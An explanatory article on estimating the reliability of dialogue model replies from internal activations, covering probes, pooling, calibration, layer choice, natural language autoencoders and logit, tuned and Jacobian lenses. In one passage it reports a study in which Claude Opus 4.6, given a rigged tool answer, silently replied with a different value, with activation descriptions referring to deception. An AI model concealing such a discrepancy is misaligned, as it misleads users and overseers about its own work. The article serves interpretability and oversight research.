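# Using internal activations to estimate the reliability of dialogue model replies

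## What are internal activations, and what makes a reply reliable?

A dialogue model, or chatbot, is a language model that produces the next turn of a conversation. Before it outputs each word of a reply, the model computes many intermediate numbers, called its internal activations. Researchers record these numbers and train small classifiers on them to estimate whether the reply is right. The classifier's output is a reliability score, which a developer could show next to the reply or use to decide when the chatbot should look something up or decline to answer.

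Most research so far deals with single factual questions and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Researchers have studied long conversations much less.

### From a question to a grid of vectors

Almost all current dialogue models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of vectors. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the design in detail. The question "What is the capital of Australia?" is enough to show the parts that matter here.

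The model first splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. This question becomes about seven tokens, counting the question mark, and the chat format adds a few markers for the start and end of the user's turn. The model then replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) from a lookup table. At this stage, the vector for "capital" is the same whether the question is about cities or money.

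A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token's vector separately. Both steps add their result to the vector they started from:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{feed-forward}_\ell$$

A token's hidden state at layer $\ell$ is the model's vector for that token after that layer. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state for "capital" contains nothing about Australia, which comes later in the question. Only the last position has access to the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. The model in that paper, Gaperon, follows the widely used Llama design and has 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers in each hidden state.

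The output layer turns the final hidden state at the last position into a prediction. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W \cdot \text{LN}(h_L))$$

Here $h_L$ is the hidden state after the last layer, LN puts it on a standard scale, and $W$ is a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying by $W$ gives each token a score, called a logit. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. For example, suppose the model has written "The capital of Australia is" and, for simplicity, that only three tokens can come next: Canberra with a logit of 6, Sydney with 5 and Perth with 2. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 72%, 27% and 1%.

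The model outputs one token, either the most probable one or a random draw from the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The reply "The capital of Australia is Canberra." takes about seven tokens. In a model of Gaperon's size, each token produces 32 hidden states, so seven tokens produce a grid of 224 vectors, or more than 900,000 numbers. Only the last row of the grid is used directly to compute the output probabilities. Reliability scores are usually computed from the other rows, which belong to the intermediate layers. Methods called lenses can translate these intermediate states into output-layer scores.

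### Four kinds of reply quality

It's less obvious what the score should estimate, because "reliable" can refer to at least four properties of a reply, and a reply can have some of them without the others.

Suppose a user pastes in a travel brochure that mistakenly calls Sydney the capital of Australia, then asks, "What is the capital according to the brochure? One word, please." The chatbot replies, "The capital of Australia is Canberra, a planned city whose site the government chose in 1908 as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne." The reply is factually correct, but it isn't grounded, because the brochure doesn't support it. It also doesn't suit the conversation, because the user wanted the brochure's answer in one word. Still, someone comparing the two replies might well prefer this one to "Sydney".

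The difference between correctness and groundedness has caused much confusion about the word "hallucination". In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) discuss a case much like the brochure, in which the supplied document puts the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, the user asks where the document says the games took place, and the model answers Paris. They count this as a hallucination even though Paris is true. They also argue that a false answer that matches the model's training data is a factual error, not a hallucination. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses the word for both problems, calling false claims "factuality" hallucinations and unsupported ones "faithfulness" hallucinations. A paper on "hallucination detection" may therefore be about false claims, unsupported claims or a mixture, and readers need to know which to interpret its results.

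Suitability has a longer history in dialogue research. *LaMDA* (2022), the paper on a Google dialogue model of that name, had crowdworkers judge separately whether a reply made sense in context and whether it was specific to that context. The second test was necessary because bland replies pass the first one easily, even though they make for poor conversation. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" and everything else with "Ok" scored 70% for making sense, and it made no false claims about the world.

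Human preference is the easiest property to collect data on and probably the weakest guide to the other three. In PRISM, a public dataset of real conversations from late 2023, 1,396 people rated 29,347 replies from 21 models. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that those ratings tracked features such as length, formatting and refusal language at least as closely as they tracked text-based measures of the qualities the survey had asked about, including factuality. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured which traits win votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare replies from two chatbots. Factual correctness helped (strength 0.11), but structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16) helped more. Confident statements helped about as much as correctness (0.10), and admitting uncertainty slightly hurt (−0.05).

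People also can't reward accuracy when they have no way to check it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) includes a fact-check of 50 items from real conversations. Only 12 replies made factual claims, and 9 of those contained at least one error. In two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but the low share of factual replies matters because most tests of reliability scores use trivia questions.

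### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input while the dialogue model itself stays fixed. The basic linear probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is a hidden state, or an average of several. The weights $w$ contain one number for each number in $h$. The dot product $w \cdot h$ multiplies each pair and adds up the results, $b$ shifts the total, and the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Take a toy hidden state of three numbers, $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$, with $w = (0.8, 0.5, -1)$ and $b = 0.2$. The total is $1.6 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.8$, and $p$ comes out at 0.69. If the probe's target is correctness, that is an estimated 69% chance that the reply is right. Many papers train the probe to detect errors instead, in which case $p$ is the chance that the reply is wrong.

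To choose the weights, a researcher collects many replies, labels each one right or wrong, and uses a standard fitting procedure (logistic regression) to find the weights that best match the labels. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, did this with answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA. They labeled an answer correct if its text matched the reference answer, which is an easy but crude test. Labeling replies for groundedness usually takes more work. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, used 15,090 replies in which human annotators had marked the passages that the source text didn't support. A probe trained on groundedness labels estimates whether the source supports a reply, so its score may be a poor guide to whether the reply is true.

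A probe for hidden states of 4,096 numbers has 4,097 adjustable parameters, which is enough to memorize a good deal of its training data, so researchers test it on replies that were not used to fit it. Mrykhin and Malykh trained on 10,000 TriviaQA answers, set aside 1,000 for choices such as which layer to use, and tested on another 17,944. If a model has answered the same prompt several times and those answers are divided between the training and test sets, the probe can do well by recognizing the prompt. To prevent this, Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, kept all replies to each prompt in the same set.

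### Ranking and calibration

The most common measure of a detector is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the detector ranks a random wrong reply as riskier than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. However, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) notes that when a test pools answers to many different questions, a probe can score well by recognizing hard questions, even if it can't tell good answers to the same question from bad ones.

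AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration concerns their size: of the replies that get a score of 70%, about 70% should be right. To measure this, researchers sort replies into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with the share of its replies that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of replies in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share right}_b - \text{average score}_b\bigr|$$

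A detector can have a good AUROC and a poor ECE, or the reverse. Suppose a detector scores eight replies, giving the four right ones 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.93 and the four wrong ones 0.95, 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90. There are 16 ways to pair a right reply with a wrong one, and the right reply has the higher score in 15 of them, so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94. But all eight scores fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1, where the average score is 0.94 and only half of the replies are right, so the ECE is 0.44. A user who saw "90% reliable" beside the lowest-scoring reply, which is wrong, would be badly misled, but the scores would still work well for a developer who only wanted to send the riskiest replies for review. A detector that gives all eight replies a score of 0.5 has an ECE of zero, but its scores can't separate the right replies from the wrong ones.

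Rathmayr and colleagues tested their probes on 2,700 held-out replies from question answering, summarization and data-to-text tasks, none of them conversational. The AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894, depending on which model supplied the hidden states, and the ECE was between 0.073 and 0.088. These results are respectable, but the calibration held only for the test set's overall mix of replies, 34.9% of which had unsupported content. Within single tasks, the ECE reached 0.121. Their work also shows how much memorization can distort results. Before the researchers limited the probes' capacity, the AUROC was 0.087 to 0.202 higher on the training data than on the test data. Compressing the hidden states to 512 numbers reduced the difference to about 0.01.

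### Who can get at the hidden states

A probe needs hidden states, which most users of commercial chatbots never receive. Li and colleagues describe a common way to sort detection methods by access: black-box methods use only the generated text, gray-box methods also use token probabilities, and white-box methods use internal values such as hidden states. Probes are white-box methods. A company can use them on a model it runs itself, and anyone can use them on an open-weight model they download. A customer who gets only text from a commercial service can't use them unless the provider shares the hidden states or calculates the score itself.

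A partial workaround is to use the hidden states of a different model from the one that wrote the reply. Rathmayr and colleagues pass the source text, question and finished reply through an open-weight model, the "observer", and train the probe on its hidden states. One probe then works for replies from several models, including closed ones. Mrykhin and Malykh tried something similar on TriviaQA and found that the size of the model supplying the activations seemed to matter more than whether it had written the answer. However, an observer's activations only show how it processed the reply, and leave out whatever happened inside the first model while it generated the answer.

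### Why confident wording is a poor guide

The evidence suggests that readers mostly can't tell from a reply's tone whether it is wrong, so they need another way to judge its reliability. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. The models did hedge more often when they were wrong (24.7% of the time) than when they were right (11.1%), but hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of just 0.56. *MRI-Eval* (2026), which tested four models on questions about MRI physics and scanners, found no usable relationship between hedging and correctness across 5,460 free-text replies.

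When an answer expresses confidence or doubt, that wording helps predict whether the answer is right. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), answers from a Qwen model with wording like "I am confident" were right 79.9% of the time, and answers with wording like "not sure" were right 28.3% of the time. But 67% of that model's answers had no such wording, and those were right 58.7% of the time. For a Llama model in the same test, only 29% of answers had no such wording.

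Readers don't make up for the missing signal. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some of the answers were badly wrong, such as one that gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of the correct 100 mg. On a five-point accuracy scale, people gave correct answers an average of 3.78 and incorrect ones 3.63. Among participants who saw a confidence indicator, a "high" indicator raised the rating by about the same amount compared with a "low" one (3.77 against 3.62), although the researchers had assigned the indicators without regard to whether the answer was right. The exact figures may not generalize because the study used only three questions, but the difference was very small in a large sample.

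Length has a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was correct. They used three older models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Participants overestimated accuracy when they saw the default explanations, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. Their estimates improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the probabilities the models had assigned to their answers.

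## How do hidden layers represent the meaning of a reply?

A reply's tone and length can mislead readers, partly because they can change while its claims stay the same. A reliability score should depend on the claims, which is possible only if the hidden states represent the reply's meaning, not just its words or the likely next word.

### Combining many vectors into one

Each layer produces one hidden state per token, so the seven-token reply "The capital of Australia is Canberra." has seven hidden states at each layer. A probe, however, takes a single vector of fixed length, however long the reply is. Pooling combines the hidden states of all the tokens, usually from one layer, into that vector.

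The method that uses the fewest resources is to keep only the last token's hidden state. The last position has access to everything before it, so its vector can contain information about the whole reply, but training doesn't require the model to collect the whole reply there. In the Canberra reply, the last token is the full stop. The model uses that position to predict what comes next, and details that don't help with the prediction may be weakly represented or missing. If a chatbot closes with "Let me know if you have any other questions!", the last hidden state comes from that pleasantry, not from the answer itself. Chen, Hu and Hong (2025), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, still use the last token when they train probes to judge answers, on the theory that its vector sums up the model's judgment of the whole sequence.

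Mean pooling averages the hidden states of all $n$ tokens:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

Averaging the token vectors uses the whole reply, but it gives "Canberra" the same weight as "of". The decisive word gets a seventh of the weight in a seven-token reply and 0.5% in a 200-token reply. Averaging can also lose word order. "It is Canberra, not Sydney" and "It is Sydney, not Canberra" contain the same tokens, so the averages of their lookup-table vectors are identical, although the replies contradict each other. In later layers the averages differ because attention has brought information from earlier tokens into later ones, but the difference can still be small compared with what the two replies share.

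Learned weighted pooling lets some tokens count for more than others:

$$v = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i h_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_i}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot h_j}}$$

The vector $q$ has as many numbers as a hidden state, and the researcher fits it on labeled replies together with the probe. If $q \cdot h$ is 2 for "Canberra" and 0 for each of the other six tokens, "Canberra" gets 55% of the weight and the others get about 7.5% each. Tokens with low weights contribute little to the result, which is a problem if the weights are wrong for the reply. Weights fitted to trivia answers, where a name usually decides whether the answer is right, may work badly for medical advice, where the decisive token could be "not" or a number. Fitting $q$ also roughly doubles the number of parameters compared with a plain linear probe, which makes it easier to memorize the training data.

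### Testing whether the vector carries meaning

If the pooled vector represents meaning, rewording a reply should barely move it, while changing the one word that decides what the reply claims should move it further. Researchers usually measure closeness with cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Here $\lVert a \rVert$ is the length of $a$, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

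In an invented example with two-number vectors, the reply "The capital is Canberra" has the vector (2, 1), the paraphrase "Canberra is the capital" has (4, 2.2), and the contradicting reply "The capital isn't Canberra" has (2, −1). For the reply and its paraphrase, the dot product is 8 + 2.2 = 10.2 and the lengths are about 2.24 and 4.57, so the cosine similarity is about 1.00. For the reply and the contradiction, the dot product is 4 − 1 = 3 and both lengths are √5, so the cosine similarity is 3/5, or 0.60. Straight-line distance would wrongly rank the contradiction as closer to the reply, at 2 compared with 2.33 for the paraphrase, because the paraphrase's vector is about twice as long as the reply's.

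A similarity of 0.60 is still fairly high because contradicting replies share a topic and most of their words. In real models, the vectors also tend to cluster along a few directions, so even unrelated texts can have a high cosine similarity. A similarity score is only useful when compared with others from the same layer and pooling method.

A probe can pick out a difference that the overall similarity obscures. With $w = (0, 1)$ and $b = 0$, a linear probe uses only the second number. Its totals are 1 and 2.2 for the two replies that name Canberra, and −1 for the reply that rules it out. If a classifier this simple can recover content from replies it wasn't fitted on, the vectors contain that content in an accessible form, though the model may not use it.

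Researchers test these ideas on public datasets. In sentence-similarity datasets, people rate how close two sentences are in meaning, and researchers check whether the cosine similarities rank the pairs in the same order. Other datasets label whether two sentences are paraphrases or whether one contradicts the other. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, also made two damaged copies of each text, with typos and split words, and checked whether the two stayed close to each other and far from copies of other texts.

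There is also some evidence from single words that a direction can represent a property. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) calculated a direction for each of 28 scales, such as kind to cruel, by averaging the differences between the vectors in ten pairs of opposites. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each direction and the vectors for 301 words. In Google's Gemma 3 models, these similarities correlated with people's ratings of the same words at between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the scale.

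However, the directions overlapped. When Kozlowski and colleagues pushed the vector for "winter" toward "beautiful", the model also associated winter more with kindness. A direction fitted to separate correct replies from incorrect ones could also overlap with other properties. The researchers used the lookup table at the model's input, so their result can't show how hidden layers represent a whole reply.

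### Why closeness doesn't show truth

The false replies "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "Australia's capital city is Sydney" should have a cosine similarity near 1, just like the two replies that name Canberra. A vector that represents meaning well does so for false claims as well as true ones, so high similarity can show at best that two replies mean the same thing, not that either is true.

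Some reliability scores, such as EigenScore, use the closeness between the vectors of several sampled answers and treat a wide spread as a sign of error. But a model that gives the same wrong answer every time will also have tightly grouped vectors. Closeness to a known correct answer would be much more informative, but the score is unnecessary when that answer is already available.

A person can judge whether two sentences mean the same thing without knowing the subject, and the similarity tests only require that judgment, but the labels for a correctness probe have to come from someone who knows the right answer.

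### Which layers carry the most meaning

Developers who want a vector for a text have usually taken it from the last layer, assuming that earlier layers contain only low-level features. Skean and colleagues tested this assumption by scoring every layer on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. Nine tasks measured sentence similarity, and ten required sorting texts into categories, such as the intent behind a customer's message to a bank. The others covered clustering, ranking search results and finding duplicates. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which generate text one token at a time like a chatbot, and BERT, which uses the whole text to process each token.

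In nearly every task, some intermediate layer performed better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often around the middle of the model. The earlier paper *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) found an improvement of at least 2% in three models on tasks from the same benchmark.

This comparison somewhat favors intermediate layers. In a model with 24 layers, it sets the highest of 23 noisy scores against the last layer's single score, and the highest will often be larger by luck. Skean and colleagues also averaged each layer's score over all 32 tasks, and intermediate layers still scored higher than the last layer. That result is more convincing because lucky results on single tasks should mostly cancel out.

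One proposed explanation is that the last layer becomes too specialized in the model's training task, which for a language model like Llama 3 is predicting the next token. A vector that is ideal for choosing between "Canberra" and "Sydney" may have lost other information about the text. Image models offer some support for this, though only one of those tested was trained on a similar task. In that model, AIM, which learns to predict the next patch of an image, accuracy peaked in the middle layers. In four image models trained in other ways, accuracy rose steadily up to the last layer.

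Skean and colleagues also found that the vectors of a text's tokens spread over fewer directions in Pythia's middle layers, and they interpret this as a filter that removes irrelevant detail. It's less clear that this compression is what makes middle layers useful. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, looked for properties that identify a good layer without any labels, mostly in BERT-like models. A wide spread was the most important one. They measured it with the effective rank, which converts the strength of each direction into a share $\pi_i$ of the total and computes

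$$e = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \pi_i \log \pi_i\Bigr)$$

Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. Batra and colleagues measured the spread among different texts, whereas the compression in Pythia was among the tokens of one text, so both findings can be right. But they don't establish why the middle layers have an advantage.

Batra and colleagues also show that the best layer depends on the pooling method. They trained probes on the layers of 25 models, all with fewer than 600 million parameters, using 13 datasets. With mean pooling, the best layer came early in 61.1% of runs. When they used only the hidden state of the CLS token, which models such as BERT place at the start of a text and use to summarize it, the best layer came late in 66.8% of runs. This is probably because an average of early hidden states works much like a list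 of the words in the text, which is often enough to identify its topic or mood. The hidden state of a single token probably doesn't hold enough information about the whole text until later layers have combined it.

The advantage of intermediate layers also varied by task. The best layer, chosen after the fact, beat the last layer by about 11 points on sentence similarity and 5 on classification, but by only 1.2 on multiple-choice questions. Of these tasks, multiple-choice questions are the closest to judging whether an answer is right. Batra and colleagues gave their four small GPT-style models only this task, and the gap was 1.6 points. In a follow-up with the larger Qwen3.5-4B, the gap was about 3.8 points, but that figure comes from six comparisons.

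A researcher building a reliability score should choose a pooling method first, then compare layers on replies kept out of both training and the final test, because these results don't justify always using the middle layer. Combining all the layers can also score worse than using one. When Batra and colleagues fitted a weighted mix of every layer to labeled data, it scored 68.3, compared with 69.2 for the last layer alone and 71.5 for the best single layer. Neither paper's experiments used chatbot replies.

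### A case study with synonyms and errors

In *Deep Hidden Cognition*, Chen and colleagues directly tested whether probes respond to changes in truth but not in wording, though with only one question. They trained a separate probe on the last-token output of every attention head, one of several units that work in parallel in each attention step of a transformer. Each training question came with one correct and one incorrect answer.

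They then took the question "What do bears wear when they fight in the wild?" and three answers to it. The correct answer was that bears' thick fur protects them, the second reworded this, and the third was the false answer that bears use hard armor. For each head, they compared the probe's estimate for the correct answer with its estimates for the other two. Rewording the answer changed the estimate little at any layer. The false answer produced much larger differences, especially in the intermediate layers and in the heads whose probes had been best at detecting errors.

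Shared wording doesn't easily explain the result. The reworded answer and the false one both begin "When bears fight in the wild", and the correct answer doesn't, yet the probes treated the reworded answer like the correct one. However, the idea of a bear in armor is strange as well as false, and a single question can't show whether the heads responded to the strangeness or the falsehood. A more plausible error, such as the wrong year for a treaty, might have produced a smaller difference.

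The case study also compares the probes' outputs, not the vectors. In the two-number example, the probe with $w = (0, 1)$ gives the same total for (2, 1) as for (−5, 1), although those vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.79. Similar estimates for two synonymous answers therefore show only that the rewording had little effect on the outputs of the probes, which Chen and colleagues had trained to separate correct from incorrect answers. The answers' vectors could still differ.

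### Translating activations into sentences

A probe can detect only the property it was trained to detect, whereas a description of the activations in ordinary language could reveal content that nobody thought to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method for producing such descriptions. The researchers developed it at Anthropic and applied it to the company's Claude models.

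A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation in place of a token in a fixed prompt and writes a short description of that activation. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the original activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. Leaving important information out of a description increases the reconstruction error.

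The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the reconstructions}}{\text{average squared error of always guessing the mean activation}}$$

If the reconstructions have an average error of 0.3 and guessing the mean has an error of 1, the FVE is 0.7. The verbalizer initially wrote nonsense because the model had never received one of its own intermediate activations as input, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries written by another Claude model. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, so even the best descriptions missed about a fifth of the variance. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a shorter account for general readers, the descriptions also became more informative as the reconstructions improved.

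One experiment shows that a description can capture something the model later uses. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, the description of its activation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. When they scaled this difference up enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled.

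In a case closer to the problem of reliability, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model replied 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, so someone reading only the reply would have had no sign that anything was wrong. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool, and a separate method of tracing the computation supported this. At the token where the model gave its answer, the descriptions also referred to deception and incorrectness. The descriptions can also contain information about the user, such as their occupation.

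The descriptions often include invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another Claude model extract checkable claims from the descriptions and compare them with the text the studied model had processed. Claims about the general theme were more likely to be right than specific details such as supposed quotations. For example, one passage about Korean historical records was described as mentioning *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle of the period that the passage never named. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as the reconstructions improved.

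The training method helps explain this, because it rewards accurate reconstruction without checking the description against the text. A wrong but related name can still help the reconstructor, because "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" indicates Korean history almost as well as a correct title would. The experiments fit this explanation. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and among false claims, deleting those related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. These were average effects, too noisy to identify which claims in a given description are false.

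Repetition is a somewhat better guide, as the researchers found that claims appearing in the descriptions of several of a text's last ten tokens were more likely to be true. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and treating individual facts with suspicion. Unreliable details are a serious limitation for a reliability score, because right and wrong replies often differ by a single name or number.

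An alternative approach uses activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer specific questions about an activation, such as which language the text is in. They also hallucinate, and the errors are harder to recognize because a question can prompt a plausible guess. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the question they gave to the oracles they had trained, the oracles' scores changed by up to 10%.

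Both methods take far more compute to run than a probe. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens to describe the activation at a single token, so describing every token of a 200-token reply would take about 100,000 tokens. A linear probe needs one dot product per vector. A developer could still use the descriptions to investigate a few puzzling replies, and then train a probe to detect what they find. Names and quotations in a description are easy to check against the conversation, but claims about what the model was inferring or planning are not. Error rates measured on the checkable claims may not apply to these other claims.

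## How do intermediate features relate to the output layer?

A natural language autoencoder needs two extra language models to describe a hidden state. A much cheaper translation uses the dialogue model's own output layer. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies that layer's normalization (LN) and matrix $W$ to the hidden state of an earlier layer $\ell$ instead of the last one:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W \cdot \text{LN}(h_\ell))$$

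The calculation is possible because hidden states have the same length at every layer. It requires no training and gives the probabilities the model would output if it skipped all layers after $\ell$.

For example, suppose that hidden states have three numbers, that only three tokens can come next, and that normalization changes nothing. The rows of $W$ are (1, 0, 0) for Canberra, (0, 1, 0) for Sydney and (−1, −1, 0) for Perth. A hidden state of (2, 1, 0) in a middle layer gives logits of 2, 1 and −3, which softmax turns into probabilities of 73% for Canberra, 27% for Sydney and less than 1% for Perth. If the last hidden state is (1, 2, 0), Sydney gets 73% instead, and the model will usually name the wrong city.

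Unless the middle layer uses its three numbers in the same way as the last layer does, we can't conclude that the model had the right answer halfway through and that later layers replaced it.

### Why the logit lens misreads early layers

The last hidden state equals $h_\ell$ plus the updates from all the later layers. The logit lens treats those updates as zero. This is a fair approximation near the end of the model, where little remains to add. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes two reasons why it fails in earlier layers.

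The lens can also mislead because the later updates may not average to zero. Suppose the remaining layers add about (−1, 1, 0) to every hidden state, whatever the question. A middle state of (2, 1, 0) then always becomes (1, 2, 0), and the lens gives Canberra 73% because it leaves out this constant shift, not because the model chose Canberra and later dropped it.

The other reason is that layers can represent the same thing in different coordinates. If the middle layer stores the evidence for Sydney in the first number and the evidence for Canberra in the second, then (2, 1, 0) already favored Sydney. When a later layer swaps the two numbers, the lens's answer changes even though the model's answer stays the same.

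The tuned lens corrects for both problems by transforming the hidden state before it reaches the output layer:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W \cdot \text{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

The vector $b_\ell$ supplies the missing constant, and the matrix $A_\ell$ translates the coordinates. In the second case, $A_\ell$ would swap the first two numbers and the lens would correctly give Sydney 73%. Each layer has its own $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$. Researchers fit them on ordinary text by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the final probabilities $p$ and the lens's probabilities $p_\ell$:

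$$D(p \,\|\, p_\ell) = \sum_v p(v) \log_2 \frac{p(v)}{p_\ell(v)}$$

The KL divergence between the final layer's and the lens's predictions is zero when they match. If the final layer gives Sydney 73% and Canberra 27%, and the lens gives the reverse, the divergence is about 0.66 bits. Fitting the lens needs no labels for right and wrong answers, because the target is the model's own output.

Belrose and colleagues measured the logit lens's bias, meaning how far its average probabilities over a large amount of text diverged from those of the model's final layer. The divergence was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an older open-weight model. On the same measure, the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits. In more than half the layers of two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top prediction was often just the input token.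 The tuned lens had much less bias and predicted the next token better at every depth.

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" reports a test in which a tuned lens fitted to LLaMA 13B was used on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by training LLaMA further. On a dataset of conversations, this lens matched Vicuna's output about as well as one fitted to Vicuna itself. A developer may therefore be able to reuse a lens after further training, but the test did not measure whether the replies were right.

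The tuned lens's extra fitting doesn't always help. *LatentLens* (2026) applied both lenses to the hidden states of image tokens in models that combine a language model with an image encoder. The tuned lens raised the share of interpretable readings by 1.8 percentage points in one model and lowered it in the other three.

### What a linear map can and can't recover

The tuned lens's transformation is an affine map: it multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give the affine map $Mh + b$ that predicts a later vector $y$ from a hidden state $h$ with the smallest average squared error:

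$$M = \text{Cov}(y, h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}, \qquad b = \bar{y} - M\bar{h}$$

$\text{Cov}(y, h)$ measures how each number in $y$ varies with each number in $h$, and the bars denote averages. Such a map can undo any combination of swapping, rotating, stretching and shifting, but it can't reproduce a step in which a number's effect depends on its size or on another number.

An affine map can lose all the information that a hidden state $h$ carries about a later output $y$. Suppose $h$ is a single number, equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and later layers square it, so that $y$ is 4, 1, 1 or 4. The covariance is zero because $y$ is the same for $h$ and $-h$. The best affine map therefore always predicts 2.5, even though $h$ determines $y$ completely. A map that uses one token's hidden state also misses information that later attention brings in from other tokens, except where that hidden state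 predicts it.

A fitted map can also produce an answer that the model has not yet computed. If hidden states that represent a spider are often followed by the word "eight" in the training text, the tuned lens can learn to output "eight" before the model has worked out the number of legs. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer in this way, and they considered it less useful than the plain logit lens for following a model's intermediate steps.

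They propose the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which measures causes instead of correlations. The researchers calculate how a tiny change to a hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the last-layer hidden states at that position and every later position $t'$. They average the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}, \qquad p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W \cdot \text{LN}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

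The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ leaves the hidden state unchanged. Because the J-lens includes effects on later positions, its top tokens are words that the hidden state makes the model more likely to produce, either next or later. Averaging over many prompts filters out effects specific to one context.

Yan and colleagues show that $J_\ell$ would equal the best-fitting matrix $M$ if hidden states followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Real hidden states don't, and in Qwen3-8B the errors from this mismatch and from nonlinear steps both grew with distance from the last layer. In the squaring example, the slope, $2h$, averages to zero, so the J-lens would also miss the connection. They also found that a small share of position pairs, many of them close together, dominates the average, which biases the readings toward the next few words. When they kept only the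 10% to 20% of positions with the strongest effects, the lens recovered intermediate concepts better.

### What the output layer leaves out

All three lenses end with the output layer, so they can only show content that affects token scores. In the three-city example, the hidden states (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, −3) both give logits of 1, 2 and −3, because every city's output vector has a zero in the third position. Both states therefore give the same probabilities, with 73% for Sydney. A linear probe with $w = (0, 0, 1)$ and $b = 0$ separates them, giving 0.95 for the first and 0.05 for the second. If the third number tended to be positive before right answers and negative before wrong ones, the probe would be a good detector, and you could not compute its score from these probabilities.

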